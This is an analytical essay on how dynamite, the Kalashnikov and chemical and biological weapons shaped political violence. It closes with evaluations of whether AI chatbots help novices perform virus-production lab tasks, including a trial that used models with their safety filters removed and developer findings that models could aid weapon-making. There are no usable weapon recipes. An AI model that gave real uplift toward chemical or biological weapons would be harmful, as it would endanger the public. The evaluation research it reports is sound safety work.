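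There is better evidence that detectives prevented attacks. London's police created the Special Branch in the 1880s to deal with the Fenians, and in the 1890s it stopped several anarchist bombings. After an anarchist killed King Umberto in 1900, Italy sent police to recruit informers among Italian emigrants in places as far apart as Buenos Aires and Vermont. In 1906 its police found three bombs beside a railway line that Umberto's successor was about to use. In 1911 they arrested three anarchists, two of whom had arrived from New York with weapons and explosives.

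Informers could also cause attacks. In Barcelona, the police paid Joan Rull to find bombs, and he planted some himself. In 1902 an informer whom the Italian police had dismissed shot at the king of Belgium with a revolver he had bought with their money. In 1911 the Russian police gave one of their agents a ticket to the Kiev opera, where he killed the prime minister. A count of the plots that police foiled in these years would include some that police had helped to start.

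Governments found it harder to identify suspects because most countries did not require passports. The French system relied on verbal descriptions of fixed features such as the ear and forehead, and an officer needed 30 lessons of two hours each to learn it. British officials in India developed fingerprinting in the mid-1890s, but most other countries took more than a decade to adopt it. Fingerprinting therefore came too late to explain why attacks fell in Italy and France around 1900.

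The murder of the Austrian empress led 21 countries to hold the first international conference against terrorism, in Rome in late 1898. Twenty of them adopted the final agreement and Britain refused to sign, according to Bantman (2019), in *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*. The French ambassador thought the agreement was worthless, and Jensen says there is no known case of the formal agreements stopping a terrorist. Police chiefs achieved more in two secret meetings, where they agreed to exchange information. One of them, Britain's Howard Vincent, who had organised the meetings, claimed that the conference had prevented anarchist attacks for a year and a half.

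Immigration laws rested on a mostly mistaken view of the threat. The United States barred foreign anarchists in 1903, after Leon Czolgosz killed President McKinley, but Czolgosz was born in the United States. Of the 27 Italian anarchists known to have been involved in attacks between 1881 and 1914, fifteen had lived abroad, but only three or four had become anarchists there. Jensen concludes that emigration seldom radicalized people who were not radical already. Excluding foreign anarchists might still have kept some attackers out of a particular country, but they could probably have entered another.

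Prosecutors also used bomb manuals against radicals. At the Haymarket trial in 1886, they introduced as evidence a manual by the German anarchist Johann Most, although they never showed who had thrown the bomb. The jury convicted eight men, and the state hanged four. Ann Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* (2015) traces the long conflict in the United States over whether to suppress such manuals or protect the right to publish them. It is hard to know how much the manuals helped bombers. Eight anarchists in America died between 1914 and 1920 when their own bombs went off too early, which suggests that they lacked some tacit knowledge.

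### Why the attacks declined

Dynamite did not become scarce, so the decline must have come mainly from fewer people wanting to attack or from more attackers failing. Jensen thinks better policing helped but social and political change mattered more. He bases this on a comparison of countries.

Harsh repression often led to revenge. The French anarchist Auguste Vaillant bombed the Chamber of Deputies in 1893 without killing anyone, and France executed him. Sante Caserio then killed President Carnot, who had refused to spare Vaillant's life. After a bombing in Barcelona in 1896, Spanish police tortured innocent anarchists. Michele Angiolillo saw one victim's scars in London and killed the Spanish prime minister in 1897.

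Italy broke this cycle after 1900. Giovanni Giolitti, its dominant politician, let unions organise and strike, which gave discontented workers another way to fight employers. He also refused to pass special laws against anarchists. When a young man tried to kill the king in 1912, Giolitti avoided the word "anarchist" and kept the attacker's picture out of most newspapers. France also had growing unions and fewer attacks. In Spain, where unions were weak and the government brutally repressed strikes, anarchists tried to kill the king in 1905, 1906 and 1913, and killed another prime minister in 1912.

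The comparison supports reform as an explanation, but Spain was also poorer and had worse police, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. Several of them seem to have worked together in Britain, which had few anarchist attacks and also had the world's largest labour movement, popular leaders and the best detectives in Europe.

Many anarchists had also turned against bombing because it drove away the workers they hoped to win over. By 1888 Most himself regretted the image of the bomb-throwing anarchist, and from the mid-1890s most of the movement rejected such attacks and put its energy into unions and education. Many of the bombers were poor and troubled outsiders with little connection to the movement's thinkers (Kassel 2009, *Terrorism and the International Anarchist Movement*), so this shift probably had a limited effect on them. But it left them with fewer admirers, and anarchist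 newspapers did not make martyrs of Spain's later assassins as they had of those in the 1890s.

The political scientist David Rapoport attributes the end of the wave to a loss of enthusiasm for assassination after the First World War, but that can't explain the earlier decline in Italy and France. In the 1920s prosperity returned to much of Europe, while dictators in Russia, Italy and Spain crushed nearly all their opponents, including the anarchists.

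Both democracies and monarchies restricted many people who had nothing to do with bombs. Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy exploited the fear of anarchists to pass laws that they later used against socialist parties, which did not support terrorism. Italy held anarchists without convicting them, and France limited what newspapers could print about anarchists' trials. British officials called Indian nationalists anarchists. In 1919 the American government responded to bombings with the Palmer Raids, rounding up large numbers of immigrants.

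None of these bombing campaigns overthrew a government, and states ended the period with political police, shared files and professional bodyguards. The history of dynamite fits Tilly's account better than Orwell's, which classed the hand grenade as a democratic weapon. Governments could use fear of the bombs to justify new powers, and the bombs did too little damage to prevent governments from using those powers.

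### Cronin's theory of lethal empowerment

Cronin's lethal empowerment theory is meant to predict which new technologies violent groups will adopt. She distinguishes closed innovation, in which scientific or military elites control access, from open innovation, in which the public can buy a technology and find new uses for it. Radar and nuclear weapons were closed, and dynamite was open. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, she argues that today's digital technologies are closer to dynamite.

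According to her theory, violent groups want weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It also helps if a weapon suits many situations, works well with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be used in unexpected ways. Dynamite had nearly all these traits, and mass newspapers, which spread at the same time, increased its effect. Her other main case is the Kalashnikov rifle, which she links to a rise in rebel victories.

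The Orsini bomb was cheap, simple, easy to hide and so famous that its name alone caused panic, yet people seldom used it. Most obviously, it lacked a large industry making and selling it for peaceful purposes. This supports Cronin's emphasis on open commerce, but it also suggests that a checklist of traits could produce many false alarms.

In the roundtable on Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that almost all of these traits also make a technology useful for good purposes. Dynamite appealed to bombers for much the same reasons it appealed to miners, so a regulator can't use the list to decide which products to restrict, and careless rules could block the benefits. Avant also thought that Cronin was too quick to treat states as protectors, when governments misuse new technology too, and that she neglected how companies and civic groups can help control it.

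Cronin replied that her subject was violence by non-state groups, and that the book describes abuses by states, including the Palmer Raids and the use of a Gatling gun against American strikers in 1892. She favours a middle course between repression and leaving technology companies alone. Her reply answers the charge that she ignored states, but it doesn't explain how to keep dynamite from bombers while still letting miners buy it. Licensing buyers might work, but only if sellers can tell bombers from miners.

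When Avant asked why the book focused on dynamite and the Kalashnikov, Cronin said that she wanted to explain two technologies with an outsized effect, and that she had also examined explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. Those failures help explain why bombers preferred dynamite, but they can't show that dynamite increased political violence overall, because people without it might have used knives and guns. Randall Law, who introduced the roundtable, points out that after the American Civil War, the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials waged the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century. Lynching, one of its main methods, needed no new technology.

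Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, noted that Nobel had no information about who used his dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer each time they took off. A company that stays connected to its product might be able to detect misuse or cut off a dangerous customer. Nobel could do neither, and a bomber he refused to supply could have bought one of the many imitations of dynamite.

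## The Kalashnikov and civil war

The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret for years, whereas Nobel's companies had sold dynamite openly from the start. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the first model, the AK-47, in the late 1940s. It is an assault rifle, which one soldier can carry and fire in single shots or in bursts. According to a review in Law and colleagues' roundtable on Cronin's book, Stalin thought the rifle gave his army an advantage and would not share it even with North Korea during the Korean War. The secrecy ended during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, when newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a rebel holding the rifle.

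### How states spread the rifle

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to win over allies and as a kind of currency, since foreigners wanted Kalashnikovs and had little use for roubles. Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland, East Germany and other friendly countries were making it. Yugoslavia worked out how to build its own by taking the Soviet rifle apart. Until 1956 the Soviet government had controlled access to the rifle. It gave up that control deliberately and could not regain it once several countries had factories. In the terms of Cronin's lethal empowerment theory, the Soviet government turned a closed technology into an open one.

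By the mid-2000s the world had between 50 and 100 million Kalashnikovs of all types, according to *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), a Small Arms Survey study by the economist Phillip Killicoat. The rifle was designed so that a Soviet soldier in thick gloves could use and repair it in the Arctic, and it is simple enough for a child soldier. But other assault rifles are almost as simple, and comparable weapons shoot further and more accurately. Killicoat suggests that the Kalashnikov owes much of its popularity to its early lead over other rifles. Copyright did not protect the design, and the Soviet Union gave many rifles to sympathetic governments and rebels.

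Governments also armed people they never meant to arm. Their allies resold the rifles to anyone who would pay. Corrupt soldiers sold weapons from their armouries, and crowds looted army stockpiles in Albania in 1997. Before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein's government left rifles around Iraq for citizens to use against the invaders, but people hoarded and sold them instead.

Private gunsmiths played a smaller part. In Pakistan's tribal areas, craftsmen can copy most factory-made guns by hand. Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) reports that their Kalashnikovs sold for about $148 in 2011 and 2012, while a factory-made one cost $1,205 in the same markets. Buyers presumably paid eight times as much for the factory-made gun because they didn't trust the copies.

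### What a rifle costs

Killicoat built the first international index of Kalashnikov prices. He looked for prices that private buyers had paid or been quoted between 1986 and 2005, and grouped them into five-year periods. More than half came from an archive of documents on the black market in small arms. The others came mainly from field reports, the American firearms bureau and an investigator who had followed the trade for 15 years. He ended up with 326 prices from 115 countries.

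| Region | Average price | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $156 | $12 | $500 |
| Former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | $303 | $50 | $1,200 |
| Americas | $520 | $25 | $2,400 |
| Asia | $631 | $40 | $6,000 |
| Middle East | $869 | $150 | $3,000 |
| Western Europe | $927 | $225 | $1,500 |

These figures are rougher than they look. Antigua, Colombia and Panama all have a price of $609 for the late 1980s, and India and Bangladesh share the same three prices, so some reports probably covered several countries. The index also lists Egypt, Ethiopia, Eritrea and Ghana under Asia. But in the 22 cases where Killicoat had more than one price for the same country and period, the prices differed by less than 30% on average.

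The index begins thirty years after the rifle stopped being secret, so it misses the collapse in cost. By then, a weapon that no rebel could get had become one that cost a few hundred dollars, and nobody seems to have recorded prices during that change. The average price was $402 in the late 1980s and $495 in the early 2000s.

Killicoat could still test why rifles cost less in some countries than in others. They cost more where the government enforced its rules well and in countries farther from Moscow. They cost less in countries whose neighbours spent heavily on their armies, probably because weapons leaked across the border, and in countries that had recently had a bloody civil war.

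Buyers in Africa paid about $200 less for a Kalashnikov than buyers elsewhere, even after Killicoat adjusted for income and other factors. He attributes the discount to Africa's porous borders, which let dealers move rifles to wherever people want to buy them. This is plausible, but he had no data on how porous the borders were and used location in Africa as a substitute. The $200 could therefore reflect some other difference between Africa and the rest of the world.

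Killicoat found little evidence for the common belief that the collapse of the Soviet Union flooded the world with cheap rifles. Prices in 1991–95 were only about $41 lower than his other factors would predict, and that gap could be chance. He suggests that the collapse changed little because dealers had already been reselling the superpowers' gifts of weapons for decades. But he had only 45 prices from before the collapse, so he could have missed a moderate effect. His factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation in prices.

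### Cheap rifles and the risk of civil war

Killicoat then added rifle prices to a standard statistical model of what makes civil wars break out. War was more likely where rifles were cheaper. A 10% rise in the price was associated with a fall of about 0.5% in the risk of conflict. He compares this to the effect of a 0.5% rise in income per person, so he presumably means 0.5% of the existing risk rather than half a percentage point.

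If so, the effect is small. In his data, a conflict began in about 6% of the five-year periods. If the same relationship held for much larger changes in price, halving the price of a rifle would raise that figure to about 6.2%, and cutting the price to a tenth would raise it to just under 7%. One possible reason, based on Hoffman's figures for muskets, is that rebels, like kings, also have to feed and pay their men, and a cheaper gun does little to reduce those costs.

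It is also hard to tell whether cheap rifles cause wars. A government that is losing control of its territory enforces its gun laws badly, which makes rifles cheaper, and is also easier to rebel against. A country that has just had a civil war has both leftover rifles and people who want revenge. In either case, rifles would be cheaper where war is more likely, even if their price did nothing to cause it.

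Gun prices rise when people expect fighting, because they buy more guns. In Iraq a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the 2003 invasion and $50 to $80 after people looted the army's stockpiles. By 2006, with the country deep in violence, a basic model cost $400 to $800. If countries on the brink of war tend to have high prices, Killicoat may have underestimated how much cheap rifles raise the risk of war. He reports that his finding held under several statistical methods for isolating the effect of price, but with only four periods of data he had to leave out some of the model's usual variables.

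Monthly prices show the influence of expectations more clearly. In 2011 and 2012, the Small Arms Survey had local researchers question arms dealers in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia. Ammunition prices in Lebanon closely followed the number of casualties across the border in Syria. In Afghanistan, the price of an AK-47 tripled during 2012 as people prepared for NATO troops to leave. A Lebanese dealer told a reporter in 2010, "People only buy grenades when they think war is coming." Prices for military rifles tend to plunge after a war. A Belgian-designed rifle that cost thousands of dollars at the height of Libya's 2011 war sold for $500 to $800 the following February.

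A low price can mean that a country is at peace, or that its government is too weak to control guns. Prices are therefore a poor warning of war unless we know why they changed. They also vary by model. In Lebanon, an ordinary Kalashnikov averaged $1,606, while a short model that dealers called the "Bin Laden", because he had been photographed with one, averaged $4,073. Killicoat's index, which relies heavily on press reports, could easily have mixed prices for different models.

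*The Price of Civil War* (Bahadur, 2022) reports on 425 weapons that researchers recorded in 13 places in Somalia in 2020 and 2021. An assault rifle cost $1,422 on average, about nine times Killicoat's figure for Somalia in the early 2000s, and Somalis were fighting one another in both periods.

Two price changes in Mogadishu, Somalia's capital, support Killicoat's view that enforcement and supply drive them. The average price rose from $731 in 2011–12 to between $1,500 and $1,800 by 2015, after the government had pushed the Islamist group al-Shabaab out of most of the city and cracked down on the open arms markets. In 2018 looters emptied a training base run by the United Arab Emirates, and the price temporarily fell from about $1,350 to $700. The figures come from different sources, but changes this large within one city are better evidence than a comparison of Somalia with Belgium.

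Bahadur also found that governments were still supplying the black market, mostly without intending to. Some of the rifles had probably come from Iranian shipments to the Houthi rebels in Yemen, and others from the Somali government's own stocks.

### The Mexican border after 2004

A change in American law came much closer to an experiment. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles, including civilian versions of the Kalashnikov, for ten years. When the ban lapsed in September 2004, California's own ban stayed in force, but Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. Smugglers could then buy these rifles legally just across the border from some Mexican towns but not from others. Congress had set the expiry date ten years earlier, so the timing was not a response to violence in Mexico.

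*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) compared killings in 106 Mexican municipalities within 100 miles of the border from 2002 to 2006. If the rifles increased killings, murders should have risen most near the crossings into the three states without a ban. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between municipalities, changes that affected all of them in a given year, closeness to the border in general, drug seizures, incomes and migration.

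After the ban lapsed, homicides rose 60% more in municipalities at the crossings into the three states than in those 100 miles away. This amounted to about 238 extra deaths a year, or 21% of all homicides in the area. Almost all the extra deaths were shootings. The increase began within three months of the lapse and lasted until the study ended.

A drug war that happened to move toward Texas at the same time could explain some of this. Cartels had been fighting over the border routes since 2001, and only three of the municipalities directly on the border faced California. The best evidence against this explanation is that the Mexican army's seizures of rifles rose near the three states, while its seizures of handguns did not rise detectably. An ordinary escalation of the drug war should have increased both.

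The same influx of rifles did far more harm in some towns than in others. For decades the PRI party had controlled most town halls, and many of its mayors took bribes to leave a particular cartel alone. These deals kept violence down because both sides expected the PRI to stay in power. Once other parties began to win elections, a cartel could no longer count on protection, and its rivals saw a chance to move in. Dube and colleagues estimated that the end of the ban would have caused 118 extra deaths a year if every municipality had had an average level of political competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation above average (higher than in roughly five out of six municipalities).

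The ban had not reduced killings in Mexico when it began in 1994. The researchers think this was partly because the old deals still held then, so rifles mattered less. Guns also last for decades, and a ban on new sales doesn't remove the ones people already own. If the durability of guns is the main reason, letting a weapon spread has quick effects that a later ban can't quickly undo.

This is the strongest evidence in the Kalashnikov's history that easier access to rifles causes killing. But it concerns drug gangs rather than rebels, and the gangs already had plenty of money, recruits and reasons to fight.

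### Why rebels began to win more often

Cronin argues the Kalashnikov also helped rebels win. She reports that they won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. She thinks other scholars have overlooked the rifle, though she doesn't claim it was the only cause.

Her figures appear to come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, and they include weak states as well as rebels. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) studied wars in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side was sometimes a state, such as Ethiopia when Italy invaded it in 1935.

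The longer record makes the rifle look less important. According to the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a summary of his work, the weaker side won 11.8% of these wars in the first half of the nineteenth century, 20.5% in the second half, 34.9% in the first half of the twentieth century and 51.2% in the second half. The trend therefore began at least a century before the Kalashnikov spread beyond the Soviet Union. The last increase, from 15 victories in 43 wars to 22 in 43, is a difference of only seven wars and could be chance.

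A count limited to guerrilla wars shows a similar early change. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated the insurgents in 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% afterwards, while the success rate of other states fell from 80% to 33%. The early figures may be too low, because some rebellions that governments crushed left no record.

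Lyall and Wilson argue that governments began losing to guerrillas more often because their armies mechanized. Nineteenth-century soldiers got their food from local people, often by force, and so learned who lived where and who hated whom. A modern army brings its supplies in trucks and may know almost nothing about the village it drives through. An army that can't tell guerrillas from farmers punishes the wrong people and creates more guerrillas. In their data, governments with more vehicles per soldier were more likely to lose. This can't be the whole explanation, because rich countries' armies also tend to fight far from home, where they have less at stake.

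They also found that governments did worse when they were occupying someone else's country, which suggests that decolonisation helped rebels win. After 1945 many rebels were fighting European empires, which, unlike national governments, could give up and go home. Nationalism also made people more willing to die for independence. Rebels in Aden or Algeria might therefore have won even with older rifles.

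Foreign sponsorship is another rival explanation. During the Cold War the superpowers gave weapons, money and training to governments and rebels. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter*, link the end of that rivalry to a change in how people fought civil wars. Most had been guerrilla wars against a stronger army, but afterwards most were between more evenly matched sides, either two regular armies or two poorly armed forces. Kalashnikovs were about as cheap after 1991 as before, so the rifle alone can't have sustained the guerrilla wars of the Cold War.

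The effects of sponsors and rifles are hard to separate because sponsors often supplied the rifles. Without the rifles, some rebels might not have survived long enough to benefit from nationalism or the enemy's mistakes. The victory rates are compatible with that, but they are not good evidence for it. To test the idea, researchers would need to know when Kalashnikovs reached each rebel group and compare those groups with similar ones that had none.

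### Better weapons for autocrats

Rulers were buying rifles and other modern weapons in the same years. The political scientist Jacob Hariri and the economist Asger Wingender recorded when each country adopted 29 important military technologies from the nineteenth century onward. They report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, among autocracies with similar incomes, those with more advanced weapons than the median were half as likely to become democracies.

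Part of the proposed explanation is that a small loyal force with modern weapons can hold off a much larger unarmed crowd, often by threat alone. Resistance to a regime made democracy more likely only in countries whose weapons were not ahead of their economic development. Western Europe industrialised and armed itself at about the same pace, so its middle classes gained strength along with its armies. Many later rulers could import artillery, and then tanks and aircraft, long before their subjects grew rich enough to challenge them.

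Modern weapons also freed rulers from some of the bargaining that Tilly described. A king who needed a mass army often had to give his people something in return for their taxes and service. Hariri and Wingender found that countries whose weapons were far ahead of their economies had more corrupt and less capable bureaucracies, and more violent repression.

The direction of causation is uncertain here too. A dictator determined to stay in power will buy more tanks, and a superpower that sends him tanks may also protect him in other ways. The researchers say they have evidence for a causal effect, but foreign backing would be hard to rule out entirely as an explanation.

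Orwell's rule fits this case better than it fits dynamite, since the second half of the twentieth century had plenty of both the rifles he called democratic and the tanks and bombers he called tyrannical. A tank is far more expensive than a musket, but it does more damage for each dollar and each soldier, so the cost of coercion also collapsed for governments that could afford tanks. Guerrillas could fight back with Kalashnikovs and hide in the hills, but an unarmed crowd in the capital could do neither.

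## Chemical and biological weapons, from Aum Shinrikyo to AI trials

Rebels in dozens of countries have used the Kalashnikov, but hardly any armed group has tried to kill people with germs or nerve gas. Experts have warned of such attacks since at least the 1990s, as biology became cheaper and more people learned it. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or any other germ weapon meant to be released into the air. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the other was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

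### What Aum Shinrikyo's money bought

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was about to end. The cult had thousands of members, including science graduates, and some estimates put its wealth as high as a billion dollars. It turned to violence after its candidates lost elections, and in 1990 it set up its first weapons laboratory. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, members sprayed a toxin from trucks that year near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The toxin had no effect, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

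The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the main published history of these programmes. Its team interviewed key members, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). When he presented the findings, Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said the two programmes differed because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained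 on viruses rather than bacteria.

Aum Shinrikyo could buy buildings, equipment and materials, but its members lacked practical experience. Because the work was secret, the cult could hardly advertise for experienced staff or ask outside experts why its germs had no effect, so it relied on loyal members. It also moved from one agent to another before it had mastered the first. The need for secrecy hurt the chemists too. Aum learned that the police were about to raid it and prepared the subway attack in a hurry, which probably kept the death toll down.

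Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that killing large numbers of people with germs may be far harder than many had claimed, since Aum failed despite its money, staff and motivation. One group's failure is weak evidence for this, because a single effort would usually fail even if every serious effort had a one in five chance of success. Bleek also notes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, so it might have learned more if the police had left it alone for longer.

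Terrorists usually have easier options than chemical or biological weapons. Thirty days after the subway attack, a truck bomb built without a laboratory killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

### Al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons partly because of Western warnings about them. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. It recruited a Pakistani government microbiologist and then Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from California. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American invasion in late 2001 ended the project, and no evidence has emerged that he produced a weapon.

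The anthrax letters killed five people in the autumn of 2001 and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for the US Army for decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

If the FBI was right, the attack cost Ivins almost nothing, because the government had already paid for his training and his laboratory. He had the skill and access that Aum had tried to buy, and he needed no helpers who might give him away. Few people have that skill and access, and those who do usually have careers they don't want to lose.

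### Two explanations for a quiet record

Political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that most attempts to make biological weapons fail for lack of tacit knowledge. She studied government programmes as well as Aum. A Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had written instructions from an older plant but still needed years of work and experienced people from that plant to make its own anthrax. In her account, much of the skill belongs to teams rather than individuals, so managers matter as much as scientists. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because people who can't talk to each other can't learn from each other's mistakes.

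Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, reached a similar view by looking at experiments that had alarmed the public. In 2002 researchers in New York made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and many people concluded that anyone could now do the same. Vogel found that the team had relied on practical skills that other laboratories struggled to reproduce. Both writers doubt that new equipment eliminates the need for skill, because people have to learn to use it.

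The rival explanation is that very few people have tried. Most terrorists want to win supporters or territory, and a plague would endanger both. Bombs and guns are familiar and more likely to work the first time. On this view, we can learn little from Aum's failure about how difficult the work is, because we would need dozens of attempts to estimate a success rate and we have only a handful.

Both explanations fit what happened when DNA sequencing became cheap. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading a million letters of DNA cost about $5,300 in 2001 and less than one cent twenty years later. The price fell almost a million-fold, far more than the price of guns ever has, and no visible rise in biological attacks followed. If skill is the obstacle, cheaper sequencing removed a cost that wasn't stopping anyone. If hardly anyone wants to attack, better access would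 add few attacks. But sequencing only reads DNA, and the price of making it has fallen much less, so the million-fold figure overstates how much cheaper an attack became.

The explanations also overlap, since expecting to fail may keep people from trying. Zawahiri's memo suggests that beliefs about difficulty affect who tries. If AI made the work look easy, some people who would never have considered it might start, whether or not the AI could help them.

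*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the American biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that security should not depend on attackers lacking skill. The paper distinguishes basic laboratory technique, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic technique. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

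If basic skill is enough to carry out a biological attack, that suggests few people want to, because hundreds of thousands already have the skill and almost none has used it this way. AI would then matter mostly by increasing the number of people who could attack. Nobody knows what share of people would release a dangerous germ if they could, but suppose it is one in ten million. A million trained people would probably include nobody like that, while a billion AI users would include about a hundred.

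### The large laboratory trial

If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, AI is a more serious development than cheap sequencing, because a chatbot can answer questions while the work is going on. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trials since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The early ones found little benefit from AI. A 2024 trial with 15 small teams found no significant difference between the plans of those with AI and those with only the web, and Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 models with 30 experts that year also found none. Those models are long obsolete, and by 2025 Anthropic was reporting uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, though that trial also tested planning rather than laboratory work.

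The largest trial in a real laboratory ran between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, and an AI industry body was among its funders.

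The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they made was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

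That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. It is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 17. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and less likely to be chance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis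 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which makes sense if much of the skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

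The result surprised experts and forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
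| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest out. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they began, though there were only 17 of them.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks and found that many who seemed to have failed at the bench in the DNA assembly task had followed plans that could not have worked. Many readers had taken the trial as proof that tacit knowledge still protects us. In the AI group, 56 people had apparently chosen the right materials for the task, but only 12 succeeded. Many of the 56 had ordered a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan,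 and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

Choosing materials requires no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who spotted the right plan may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, much of the failure came from an error in planning, which is easier for AI developers to fix than a novice's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions.

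The effect of AI is much larger in studies that leave out laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

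The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, has a similar result for writing laboratory plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as almost five times more likely, but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 20% of people had succeeded without AI, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% succeeded with it, which is 2.7 times as likely. Transformer also reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in AISI's internal studies. That is in the opposite direction from Hong's main result, but AISI had not yet released most of its results, so outsiders can't compare the two.

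### What developers concluded in 2026

Hong's models are now more than a year old, and developers' judgements have changed since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic went further in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, judging that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon, though it was unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model the same way.

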